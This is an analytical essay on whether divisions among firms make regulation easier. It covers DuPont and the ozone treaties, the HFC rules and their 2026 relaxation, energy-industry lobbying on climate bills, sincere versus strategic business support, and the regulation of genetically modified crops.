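Greenpeace showed that there was another option in 1992, when it persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. The larger German companies campaigned against the design and then copied it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90% of Germany's household market. The design did not catch on in the United States, where safety regulations effectively excluded it and manufacturers had already committed to HFCs.

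Falkner developed his idea of technological power from this history. A producer that invested in HCFCs made an HCFC-based transition look realistic and other transitions look speculative. But this power weakened as soon as customers found an alternative themselves. By 1990, chemical companies had almost no such power left over aerosols but still had a great deal over refrigeration.

His account needs one qualification from Kelsey. Corporate choices limited what governments could ask for, but government action had prompted those choices. Companies had identified promising substitutes by the early 1980s and shelved them. They started building commercial plants only after the Montreal Protocol, and by the London meeting DuPont had spent nearly $250 million on substitutes. In what Kelsey calls a "green spiral", a weak first rule leads companies to invest in complying with it, and the investment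 gives them a reason to accept or even seek a stricter one.

Customers who had been slow to replace CFCs could still win concessions. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but American car makers were only beginning to introduce air conditioners without them that year. About 140 million cars on the road needed CFCs for servicing. The car makers lobbied, and the US government, which had been pressing for a faster phase-out, asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

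### Long lives for HCFCs

The producers' main achievement was keeping HCFCs legal for decades. In early 1989, the EPA assured American industry that it would protect HCFC-22 in the coming talks. At the London meeting, governments agreed only to a voluntary end date. In 1992, American negotiators won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030.

DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. It argued publicly that nobody would build HCFC plants if a ban was near, and that customers would then keep using CFCs, which were far worse. This argument has some merit. HCFC-123, for example, had less than 2% of the ozone-depleting potential of a common CFC, so a delay in replacing CFCs could easily have done more harm than the substitute. But the argument is a much weaker defense of an end date of 2040, because the aerosol and electronics industries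 had already shown that some users could skip HCFCs entirely.

Producers were also divided over HCFCs. DuPont and Atochem had invested in them, while ICI had put most of its money into HFCs and had little to lose from an early HCFC ban. The American and European positions therefore reversed. The United States, which had argued for strict limits on CFCs in the mid-1980s, now defended HCFCs with French support, while most of Europe wanted an earlier phase-out. The split among producers did not lead to a short deadline, perhaps because companies that used refrigeration equipment also wanted a long one.

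DuPont did not get everything it asked for. Congress wrote an eventual ban on HCFC-22 into the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. It also introduced a tax to capture some of the extra profit producers would make on CFCs as supplies ran short.

### Other explanations for the treaty

DuPont says it followed the science. This fits a theory that the political scientist Peter Haas applied to ozone, that networks of experts who agree about a problem persuade governments and companies to act. The timing supports him, since both of DuPont's announcements came soon after alarming findings. But scientists had not established the cause of the ozone hole when governments were negotiating in Montreal. The strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible, from aircraft flown over Antarctica, arrived just after they signed. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the hole at first prompted political action because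 it frightened people in a way that a slow decline in ozone never had.

Scientific agreement also can't explain why Britain and France, which had the same reports, moved at different speeds. Kelsey adds the case of methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting chemical used in farming, which came up for negotiation in 1992. By then governments accepted the science of ozone loss, yet they agreed only to freeze methyl bromide at 1991 levels. Farmers had not been through an earlier round of regulation and had no substitutes ready. The comparison is suggestive, though methyl bromide may simply have been harder to replace. Karen Litfin, in a book that Falkner quotes, attributes the later revisions to observations of unprecedented ozone loss and rapid progress with alternatives. That explanation seems about right, and it gives companies a large role but not the only one.

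The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises American self-interest. He argues that the US government expected the treaty's benefits, chiefly fewer skin cancers, to far exceed its costs, and that the country would have gained even by acting alone. If so, Washington had good reason to press for a treaty whatever DuPont said. But any estimate of the costs depends on whether substitutes exist and what they will sell for. The companies knew most about that, so a hostile industry could have made the same treaty look much more expensive.

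The threat of domestic regulation is a more serious rival explanation, because it accounts for DuPont's decision as well as the government's. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed in 1986 that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change, while EPA was pushing for about ten. An international treaty offered a slower timetable and would bind European competitors too. The government's willingness to regulate therefore helped cause the split in industry, which then made regulation easier. The split still mattered, since car makers and refrigeration companies faced the same threat and went on resisting.

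Another explanation is the treaty's trade measures, which restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. These measures gave reluctant governments a reason to join and made it harder for producers to avoid the controls by moving abroad. But they can't explain why the main producing countries wanted a strict treaty, or why those countries changed their positions at different times under the same rules.

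In his history of the ozone negotiations, Edward Parson gives much of the credit for the later revisions to the expert panels that assessed which uses of the chemicals companies could replace. In 1989 one panel, organised by the UN Environment Programme, concluded that countries could cut the five controlled CFCs by over 95% by 2000. A 1991 report found that they could eliminate nearly all use between 1995 and 1997. The panels included industry specialists, so Parson's explanation overlaps with Falkner's. But it suggests a different mechanism, in which engineers from several industries examined together what was feasible, so negotiators did not have to rely on one producer's claims.

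Governments might have agreed to a treaty in 1987 even if DuPont had kept fighting it. The United States and Germany both had their own reasons to want one, and Atochem's opposition did not stop it. But the Reagan administration was a doubtful supporter. Kelsey, again citing Benedick, reports that it nearly withdrew from the 1985 Vienna Convention, the agreement under which governments later negotiated the Montreal Protocol, and that American industrialists helped to prevent this. If their companies had been lobbying against a treaty two years later, they might have delayed or weakened it. The case that DuPont made the treaty possible rests mostly on this argument, which is plausible but unproven. The case that it influenced the phase-out is stronger, because the company publicly endorsed that goal before governments adopted it, and ICI changed its mind before Britain did.

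### The same pattern with HFCs

HFCs solved the ozone problem but created another because they are powerful greenhouse gases. R-404A, an HFC refrigerant that DuPont developed, traps 3,922 times as much heat as the same amount of carbon dioxide. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to reduce the use of HFCs.

Producers again had new products to sell. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in refrigerants called HFOs, according to The Intercept's *How a DuPont Spinoff Lobbied the EPA to Stave Off the Use* (2018). The Alliance, now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, urged President Trump in 2018 to send the amendment to the Senate, arguing that it would give American companies a head start. Chemours had also asked EPA to protect its investment from competition by "natural" refrigerants such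 as propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide, which are unpatented and warm the climate very little. As with HCFCs, the company supported ending use of the old chemical and wanted the government's help in determining what replaced it.

Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in 2020, and the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022. The Act reduces the supply of HFCs and lets EPA restrict their use in particular products. EPA did so in 2023 for more than 40 types of use. Businesses supported the law, but not every detail. EPA's *Petitions for Reconsideration of the Technology Transitions 2023 Final Rule* lists requests for changes from both the Alliance and Chemours.

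In May 2026 the Trump administration relaxed several of these restrictions. New supermarket systems had faced a limit of 150 or 300, depending on the equipment, on a scale of warming where carbon dioxide scores 1. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) raises the limit to 1,400 until 2032 and gives semiconductor makers until 2030 to replace certain chillers. The agency said the old rule forced expensive technology on consumers, and estimated that the changes would save equipment owners $976 million through 2050. Much of the pressure came from users. According to National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026), food retailers had complained about costs and a lack of substitutes, and a semiconductor trade association had challenged the earlier deadlines.

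Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* that American manufacturers objected to the delay. In June a group of heating and cooling distributors and two contractors' associations went to court. They object that the law keeps cutting the supply of HFCs while the new rule increases demand, according to the distributors' association HARDI (2026). They say EPA's own analysis projects that refrigerant prices will rise 12% to 24% by 2029. They welcomed another part of the rule, which lets their members install air conditioners left over from before 2025.

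Gray (2026) reported in July, in *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*, that several state attorneys general and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, have also sued. The relaxed rule took effect on 27 July 2026. The AIM Act still stands, and in June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how EPA has carried it out, according to Kurt (2026) in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*. The total supply of HFCs is therefore still due to fall, but supermarkets have won several more years to install equipment that uses them, much as car makers won an extra year of CFCs in the 1990s.

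## Why did divisions among energy firms produce weaker climate rules?

Energy companies disagreed about climate change at least as openly as chemical companies had about CFCs, but governments achieved much less. Within three years of signing the Montreal Protocol, governments had agreed to end CFC production. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set industrialised countries an average target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 5.2%, and the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it.

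Climate rules were weak because coal and oil companies had far more to lose than CFC producers, and because the companies that broke with them often had little influence over the legislators whose votes were needed. The divisions among energy firms did not cause the weak rules.

### The break-up of the Global Climate Coalition

In 1988 governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to review climate science. Soon afterwards, more than 40 companies and business associations formed the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), the first lobby group devoted to climate change. Its mostly American leaders argued that the science was uncertain and that limits on emissions would be expensive. Its members included electric utilities as well as oil and coal companies. UCSB's *Defiant Energy*, a history of the utilities' campaign, quotes a 1993 article in which their trade association promised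 "cooler days, warmer nights, and better vegetables".

European companies were more conciliatory until the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon-based energy. According to Falkner, they responded with what The Economist called "the most ferocious lobbying ever seen in Brussels". The Commission then made the tax conditional on similar measures in other industrialised countries, and the tax never became law. Falkner counts the absence of binding targets from the 1992 climate convention as a major success for the fossil fuel industry, although many fossil fuel companies would have preferred no convention.

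Insurers moved furthest from the GCC's position. By 1992 Munich Re and Swiss Re, which insure other insurance companies, were warning that climate change could eventually bankrupt their industry. At talks in Berlin in 1995, insurers openly supported a strong treaty. A group of chemical and electronics manufacturers accepted that warming was a threat but asked for plenty of time to develop new technology. Governments that wanted binding targets could now discuss costs with companies that did not simply oppose them. The Berlin talks ended with an agreement to negotiate specific commitments for industrialised countries within two years.

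Oil companies were dividing too. In 1995 a Shell executive told the World Energy Congress that the world should prepare for an orderly move to renewable energy. BP's American subsidiary left the GCC in October 1996. In May 1997, BP's head, John Browne, called for precautionary action on climate change and announced a major investment in solar power.

Two months after Browne's speech, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed a treaty that spared developing countries. BP and Shell were European companies. American oil and coal producers were still united, and they had concentrated their lobbying on Congress because the international talks were going against them. A split between American and European firms weakens an industry in international negotiations, but it may not weaken the industry's lobbying of a particular legislature.

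The Senate's resolution did not bind the president, but the US constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. At Kyoto, American negotiators won the right to meet targets partly by trading emissions permits, but not the binding targets for developing countries that the Senate had demanded. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

Ford, DaimlerChrysler, GM and Texaco left the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) between December 1999 and February 2000. After Kyoto, many companies thought limits on carbon were likely and had started to include the cost in their plans. But leaving the GCC did not always mean supporting the treaty, which Texaco still opposed. President Bush withdrew the United States from the protocol in 2001. In Falkner's view, Bush's position did not reflect American business as a whole, and oil and coal companies prevailed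 because they were especially close to his administration. The GCC then had little left to oppose, and it closed in 2002.

Canada had almost the opposite experience. In *The business campaign to prevent Kyoto ratification*, Macdonald describes how the oil and gas industry united nearly every other manufacturing and resource industry, along with the three main national business associations, against the treaty. The campaign was the largest effort Canadian business had ever made to influence federal environmental policy, but the House of Commons endorsed ratification in December 2002. Macdonald attributes the defeat to weak public support for the companies and to the prime minister's office, which had taken over the decision from government departments and pushed the provinces aside.

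So Canada's energy industry lost despite being nearly united, soon after a divided American industry had won. A Canadian prime minister with a parliamentary majority could ratify a treaty that an American president could not. But Macdonald warned that business might recover its losses when the government negotiated how to carry out the treaty, and in 2011 Canada announced that it was withdrawing.

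### A bill based on a corporate plan

By the mid-2000s American states and cities were adopting their own climate policies. Companies worried about following different rules in different places, and many expected stricter federal policy too. Falkner published his account in 2009, when many large American companies had come to support mandatory limits and Congress was about to test how much difference that made. He wrote that business conflict had "opened up political space" but that the direction of American policy was still uncertain.

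In 2007 a group of large companies and environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to campaign for a national cap-and-trade law. Its members included Alcoa, BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar. In January 2009 it published a detailed plan. Kennard tested her theory on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, better known as Waxman-Markey after its two sponsors, and notes that it followed USCAP's draft directly. The bill would have cut American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050.

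*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) explains that the partnership needed some Republican votes to get the bill through the Senate, because Democrats from coal and oil states were likely to vote against it. It had reason to hope for Republican support, since John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, had repeatedly sponsored bills to limit carbon. USCAP's leaders left much of the persuasion to their business members, expecting them to deliver the Republican votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013).

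The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings, and opponents paid for advertisements aimed at undecided senators. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill because he could not find the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Every Republican senator, including McCain, had refused to support any version of it.

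The companies in USCAP could show that carbon limits were not simply an attack on business, but by then the bill's opponents had greater worries. Voters feared for their jobs and household budgets during a recession. Skocpol argues that many Republican politicians also had strong ideological and career reasons to avoid environmentalists and any business leaders allied with them. If so, a Republican senator who agreed with Duke Energy could anger his party's activists and gain very little in return.

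Geography was another problem. In *The home state effect*, Meckling and Trachtman found that electric utilities' positions on the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's later attempt to limit emissions from power stations, depended partly on the climate policies and politics of their home states. This was in part because utilities that states regulate have reason to stay on good terms with their state governments. If the same was true in 2009, corporate support would have been strongest in states whose senators needed the least persuading. Because every state has two senators regardless of population, Wyoming, which mines more coal than any other state, has as many Senate votes as California.

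Skocpol thinks health reform did better than the climate bill because its supporters had organised around the country, while USCAP put its effort into bargaining with members of Congress and buying advertisements. Many of the climate bill's supporters blamed its failure on the recession, or on Obama for putting health care first. Skocpol is not convinced by either explanation, because health reform went through just as many crises and the same Congress passed it.

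Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* warns against reading too much into the bill's failure. It argues that without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, the bill would have passed and people would now be praising USCAP's strategy. Skocpol says that no version of the bill could have come near 60 votes, while Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, says the Democrats were only a handful short. Grist is probably right that the bill would have had a much better chance under simple majority rule. But USCAP knew about the filibuster when it chose to rely on companies to win over Republicans, and the companies didn't win over any.

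### Who lobbied, and how effectively

Lobbying money only partly explains why opponents of climate rules won. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, estimates that organisations spent over $2 billion lobbying Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016, 3.9% of all lobbying expenditure. Fossil fuel companies, transport companies and utilities spent far more than environmental groups. But totals for whole industries do not show the divisions within them. According to Scientific American's *Clean Energy Firms Lobby Congress as Much as Dirty Firms Do*, Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility that backed cap and trade, spent $27 million on lobbying in 2008. Southern Company, a utility on the other side of the debate with a carbon footprint 40 times as large, spent $14 million.

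Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, tried to measure what lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill achieved. Companies had spent more than $700 million on this lobbying, about 14% of all lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010. To find out which companies stood to gain or lose, Meng and Rode used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law and the price of a bet showed how likely traders thought that was. They compared changes in this price with changes in the share prices of companies that had lobbied on the bill. For example, if a company's shares fell by 0.2% each time the odds of passage rose by ten percentage points, investors expected the law to cost the company about 2% of its value.

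The expected winners included General Electric and Pacific Gas and Electric, while the expected losers included Marathon Oil, Boeing, Walmart and Ford. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) reports that the two groups spent similar amounts. Meng and Rode put their estimates into a game-theoretic model in which companies spend money to raise or lower a bill's chances, and concluded that the losers' lobbying was more effective. They estimated that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. An earlier estimate put the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, so the 13-point drop amounts to about $60 billion in expected damage.

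This is the best available measure of how corporate division affected a climate bill, and it doesn't support the idea that division helps governments. Many large companies expected to gain from the bill and lobbied heavily, but lobbying overall still made it less likely to pass. However, the estimate also implies that without lobbying the bill would have been only slightly more likely to pass than to fail. The estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe the same Congress without lobbyists.

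The results also don't measure the effect of open corporate support. Meng and Rode classified companies by how investors expected the bill to affect them, since companies' own statements may be misleading. A company that expected to lose might have publicly supported the bill while lobbying for more free permits or a later deadline.

Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that the losers may have been better at lobbying because they organised together more effectively, were better informed about the bill's consequences, or lobbied on related issues at the same time. Meng and Rode could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

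*Electric utilities and American climate policy* (Kim, Urpelainen and Yang, 2015) offers some support for the first. The researchers compared lobbying reports from 2009 and 2010 with the fuels that utilities used. Of the 1,655 utilities in their data, only 4.9%, or about 80, lobbied on Waxman-Markey in their own names. Utilities that generated more power from renewable sources or natural gas were more likely to do so. Burning more coal made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for a utility's generation from other fuels. They found the same pattern for three climate and energy bills in the Senate.

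Kim and colleagues find that coal-burning utilities worked mainly through trade associations to stop legislation altogether, while firms expected to gain from a climate law lobbied individually for provisions that would benefit them. Opponents have an advantage even when both sides spend the same amount, because they only have to agree that the bill should fail, whereas a wind company and a gas company that both want a law may want very different ones. Because opponents worked mainly through associations, counting only the utilities that lobbied individually would have overestimated the industry's support for the bill. An important limitation of the study is that American lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but don't record which side it took.

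Meng and Rode suggest giving more free permits to the companies most likely to oppose a bill. In Kennard's model, such help can backfire by weakening other firms' support. The evidence from Waxman-Markey seems to favour Meng and Rode, since opposition from the firms that stood to lose hurt the bill's chances more than support from the winners helped them. But the extra free permits would have left less money for everything else supporters wanted from the bill.

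### What coal and oil companies had to lose

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but a coal company gets nearly all its revenue from coal. Colgan, Green and Hale (2021) base a theory of climate politics on such differences in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*. They classify asset owners by two broad kinds of asset. "Climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields, contribute to climate change and would lose value if governments limited emissions. "Climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value as the climate changes. Many companies and investors own both.

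The three scholars call a conflict "existential" when it threatens to eliminate something completely and that thing is central to its owner. A ban on CFCs would eliminate the product, but CFCs were not central to DuPont. Strict climate policy meets both conditions for coal companies. The scholars cite an estimate that limiting warming to 2°C could cost the fossil fuel industry $4 trillion.

Oil companies also find it hard to move into another business, because their reserves, refineries and drilling technology have few other uses. An individual owner can sometimes sell an asset such as a coal mine, but the buyer then has the same reason to oppose climate policy, so the sale does not reduce the number of opponents.

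Falkner emphasises that energy companies, unlike DuPont, lacked the technology to supply substitutes for their own products. BP could invest in solar panels and call for precautionary action, but it could not offer to replace the world's coal-fired power stations. Falkner wrote in 2009 that nothing could fully replace fossil fuels in the short or medium term. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper since then, so this explanation fits the 1990s better than the 2020s.

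The companies with most to gain from climate policy were slow to organise. Colgan and colleagues argue that in the 1980s and early 1990s the owners of vulnerable assets generally didn't know how much they stood to lose. Insurers did know, but Falkner points out that they struggled to move their large investments out of fossil fuels, which limited how much financial pressure they could apply. Other owners have since become more active. In 2017 investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 governments in support of the Paris Agreement, and in 2018 associations of Californian crab fishermen sued thirty fossil fuel companies over damage to their fisheries. But writing a letter takes little effort, and many of the investors also own shares in oil companies. In the later book *Existential Politics*, Green, one of Colgan's colleagues, still describes the owners of green assets as few and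 politically weak.

Kelsey argues that corporate divisions could still make a difference on a problem as hard as climate change. Denmark and California adopted strict climate policies of their own, although neither could solve the problem alone. She thinks a green spiral, in which early rules prepare companies for stricter ones, took place locally. The Kyoto Protocol was too weak to start one in the United States, which never ratified it, or in China, which had no binding target under it.

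Her argument explains well why places that started with similar technology ended up with different policies. It is less helpful in explaining why the first international rule was so weak, which still seems to be mainly due to the size of the potential losses.

Even at the state level, divisions among companies have not always kept legislatures from giving way to the most powerful ones. *Who Pays for Environmental Policy?*, a study of American state climate and renewable energy policies based partly on 111 interviews, found that businesses wanted different things but that investor-owned utilities got what they wanted in every case.

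### Retreats in the 2020s

Corporate support for climate policy revived when the government offered subsidies. The Daily Climate reports that electric utilities lobbied for President Biden's climate bill once billions of dollars were at stake. Congress passed it in 2022 as the Inflation Reduction Act, which relied heavily on tax credits and did not cap emissions. Democrats used a budget procedure that prevents a filibuster, so they needed only 51 Senate votes, including the vice-president's, and none from Republicans. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the credits early.

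The utilities had never been united behind strict rules. InfluenceMap's *Utilities Lobbying to Slow Energy Transition in United States* (2022) found that four of the 25 largest investor-owned utilities broadly supported strong climate policy, ten had a mixed lobbying record and eleven obstructed it. Companies had also continued to leave the most hostile lobby groups, as they had left the GCC. *Coal's Lonely Lobbyists* (Smyth 2016) lists major companies that quit three coal associations. American Electric Power stayed in one of the three but said it did not share all of that association's positions.

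Some oil companies have weakened or dropped their climate plans. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023, then abandoned it in February 2025 and raised its planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year. In 2024 Shell weakened its 2030 climate target and dropped another for 2035. A company can change its business plans without changing its position on a law, but these reversals show how easily an oil company can return to its old business while it still owns the oil fields. DuPont, by contrast, had invested so much in CFC substitutes that it would have lost money if governments had relaxed the ozone treaty.

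Because Waxman-Markey failed, federal limits on greenhouse gases have depended on the Environmental Protection Agency's general powers over air pollution. Meng pointed out during the first Trump administration that this made the limits easier to dismantle. In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed repealing the limits for power stations and loosening standards for mercury and other toxic pollutants. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that campaigns against utilities' lobbying, reported that the main associations of investor-owned, cooperative and public utilities had all filed comments supporting weaker federal standards.

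In February 2026 the agency also revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. Tesla, which makes only electric cars and earns money by selling emissions credits to other manufacturers, had urged it to keep both the finding and the limits.

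## Do divisions among firms cause regulation, or follow from it?

Companies often start supporting a rule shortly before a government adopts it. Their support may make the rule possible, or they may change sides because they see the rule coming. In the second case, the split among firms would be a result of the coming regulation. This is the most serious objection to the business conflict account, and dates alone are rarely enough to answer it.

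A third factor, such as a public scare like the one over the ozone hole, can produce the same pattern because it may move both companies and legislators. Suppose there are 100 proposed rules, and half have strong public pressure behind them. Governments ignore what companies want, and adopt 80% of the proposals with strong pressure behind them and 20% of the others. Companies divide over 70% of the first group and 20% of the second.

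| Public pressure | Industry | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Divided | 35 | 28 |
| Strong | United | 15 | 12 |
| Weak | Divided | 10 | 2 |
| Weak | United | 40 | 8 |

In this example, division has no effect on whether governments adopt a rule, yet they adopt 30 of the 45 rules that divide an industry (67%) and only 20 of the 55 that do not (36%). Comparing those two rates would wrongly suggest that division nearly doubles a rule's chances. A fair test would compare rules under similar pressure, but pressure is hard to measure.

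A split among firms can also be both a result of likely regulation and a cause of it. Suppose a company changes sides because it thinks a rule has a 60% chance of passing, and its support raises the chance to 90%. The objection succeeds completely only if the government would have adopted the same rule at the same time without the company's help.

### Sincere and strategic support

A company's support for a rule is sincere rather than strategic when the company prefers the rule to no rule. Much of the best research on this distinction concerns pensions and health insurance, because historians can read the private papers of the business organisations that fought over these policies.

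Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, explain how strategic support can mislead a historian. Suppose employers want no public pension, but an election makes some kind of pension certain. Congress then chooses between a generous scheme and a modest one, and employers back the modest one. If it passes, they seem to have won, even though they had already lost when the election ruled out having no pension.

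They also warn against inferring employers' original positions from their later ones. Employers who opposed a law may accept it once they see no chance of repeal, or after they have softened it during implementation, and some may come to like it. The law can also change which companies exist, as those it hurts shrink or close and those it favours grow. A survey of an industry ten years after a strict safety rule would reach only the surviving companies, which might support the rule even if nearly every company had opposed it at the start.

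Employers' support for accident compensation in the early twentieth century looks sincere by comparison. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers sent questionnaires to 25,000 American employers, and 95% favoured automatic compensation for workers injured in industrial accidents. Employers had their own reason to want a change, because injury lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. State compensation laws began to spread that year, and Hacker and Pierson find that none threatened the profits of local businesses.

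Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65, is much more disputed. *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) tracks what the NAM and the US Chamber of Commerce said about it before and after the 1964 election. In January 1964 both told Congress that the programme was unnecessary. That September the NAM instructed its field staff to get as many businesses as possible to lobby the House against it. In November Lyndon Johnson won the presidential election by a landslide, and the new House had 69 first-term Democrats.

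Three weeks later the NAM told a meeting of large companies that only two members of the House committee responsible for Medicare could be relied on to oppose it. The NAM urged its members to back a plan for voluntary insurance by John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican, so that they could at least argue for separate financing if Medicare was inevitable. In February 1965 an NAM official wrote to Byrnes listing five features of his plan that the official thought industry could strongly support. All five were improvements on the administration's plan rather than reasons to prefer the Byrnes plan to having no programme.

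Medicare's likely cost to employers had hardly changed in those few months, while its chance of passing had risen sharply. Broockman therefore concludes that the support was strategic. The support also contributed to a larger law than the one business had been trying to limit. Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, combined the administration's hospital insurance with the Byrnes plan and a third proposal, which the American Medical Association had drafted to stop Medicare. The combined law passed in July 1965.

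Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, disagrees, arguing that business was deeply divided over Medicare and that many large corporations sincerely supported it. Some already paid for their retired workers' health care, and in July 1964 the car workers' union estimated how much Medicare might save the three biggest car makers. He considers the NAM a poor guide to business opinion, partly because of its links to the far-right John Birch Society, and says that the official who wrote to Byrnes was not stating the association's position.

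Broockman has a good reply about the NAM's members, who were almost unanimously opposed in a poll it took in January 1965. In *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences* (2019), he restates his general method, which is to trace how stated positions change with the political situation. His explanation of why the two organisations softened their tone seems right. But Swenson may still be right about individual large employers, since an association that opposes a rule may have members who quietly want it, and the business conflict account is mainly about individual firms.

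The wider argument is also unresolved. In *Business and the Welfare State*, a review of this research, Paster describes both the extent and the sources of business support for social policy as disputed.

### How to tell them apart

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If a company asked for a rule before anyone expected one, its support was probably sincere. If it came out in favor just after an election or a court ruling made the rule likely, we should suspect that its support was strategic. This test can mislead when the same event also changes the company's interests, for example by persuading its customers that the product is dangerous.

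Private documents help show what a company wanted, especially if it said different things to different audiences. After the 1964 election, the National Association of Manufacturers still urged its members not to surrender on Medicare while it prepared to bargain in Washington. But private letters also have to be read in context. Broockman compares the letter to Byrnes to a patient asking a dentist for a less painful root canal, which doesn't show that the patient would enjoy the operation.

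Opposition can also be strategic. A company that likes a bill may pretend to be reluctant in order to win another concession, so a researcher who distrusts every statement of support should also distrust some complaints.

The most informative evidence is probably what a company does after the threat of regulation fades, as suggested earlier for hedging firms. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, applied similar reasoning to the American fight over cap and trade in 2009 and 2010. He found that industry mainly worked to keep the status quo, but joined the coalition for a climate law to shape one that might be inevitable. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the coalition in February 2010, weeks after Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat, which gives some support to this reading.

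Irja Vormedal replies in *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?* (Cambridge University Press) that business support for climate action grew after the bill failed. When President Trump planned to leave the Paris Agreement in 2017, the heads of 30 large American companies publicly urged him to stay, and so did ExxonMobil. As with the carbon tax plan of the same year, hedging does not easily explain this, which suggests the support was sincere. The evidence is limited, though, because the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, so a company could support it at almost no cost and still oppose a binding limit on its emissions.

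Insincere support can become sincere, as DuPont's did once it had invested in substitutes for CFCs. Even insincere support may therefore help a government that can adopt a first rule quickly and make companies invest before they change their minds.

### Genetically modified crops

Agricultural biotechnology is the third case in Falkner's book on business conflict. In late 1986 four executives of Monsanto, the leading company in the field, visited Vice President George Bush and asked for federal rules on genetically modified food before the company had any such product to sell, according to *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001).

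The Reagan administration was promoting deregulation, so Monsanto had little reason to hedge against a stricter White House. It may have worried about other opponents, since campaigners had already used the courts to delay a field trial of modified bacteria. Federal approval could also have reassured shoppers. One of the executives, Leonard Guarraia, described the meeting to the reporters about fourteen years later, and he may have remembered his own motives as better than they were.

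Monsanto's request for regulation is a weak test of the business conflict account, because the rules it got were not very demanding. The administration had already decided in June 1986 to regulate biotechnology mainly under existing laws. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would treat most genetically modified foods like any other food, and let companies decide whether to consult it before selling them. A company that asks for this kind of regulation is seeking official reassurance for its customers, so its request is little evidence of whether a government could impose a costly rule on it.

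The real division came in Europe, between biotechnology companies and supermarkets. In 1996 two British chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling a clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, and it sold well. Later that year American modified soybeans began to arrive mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not avoid them. Britain's continuing crisis over "mad cow" disease had also damaged trust in official assurances about food, and environmental groups campaigned against the crops. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, said it would remove modified ingredients from its own-brand products, and most of the large British chains followed in 1999.

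European governments were tightening their rules on genetically modified crops at about the same time. Austria banned a modified maize in 1997, and the European Union began to require labels on food containing modified soya or maize in 1998. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until it had stricter rules, and the Union approved no new modified crops until 2004.

This looks like the third-factor problem from the start of the section. Worried consumers put pressure on both supermarkets and politicians, and some governments had acted before any supermarket did. The supermarkets' decision to stop selling these foods still changed the politics. A minister who restricted the foods was no longer taking a product away from shops that wanted it, and biotechnology companies had lost the allies most able to tell the public that the food was safe.

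The international treaty on these crops, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, followed in January 2000. Negotiators had failed to finish it in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 because the United States, Canada, Argentina and three other agricultural exporters objected to its terms. A biotechnology industry coalition that claimed to represent more than 2,000 companies lobbied against strict controls. No leading seed company supported international controls the way DuPont had supported them for chemicals that deplete the ozone layer.

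Governments adopted the protocol anyway. An exporter must get the importing country's consent before first sending it a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed. The importing country may refuse even if the science is uncertain. But exporters won an important concession for grain shipped for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade. This grain does not need consent under this procedure, and exporters only have to state in the shipping papers that it may contain modified organisms.

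Governments also largely left out medicines for people, which gave pharmaceutical companies less reason to fight a treaty about crops. Negotiators again used differences among firms, this time by accepting a narrower treaty that left some potential opponents with little at stake, rather than by winning over a supporter.

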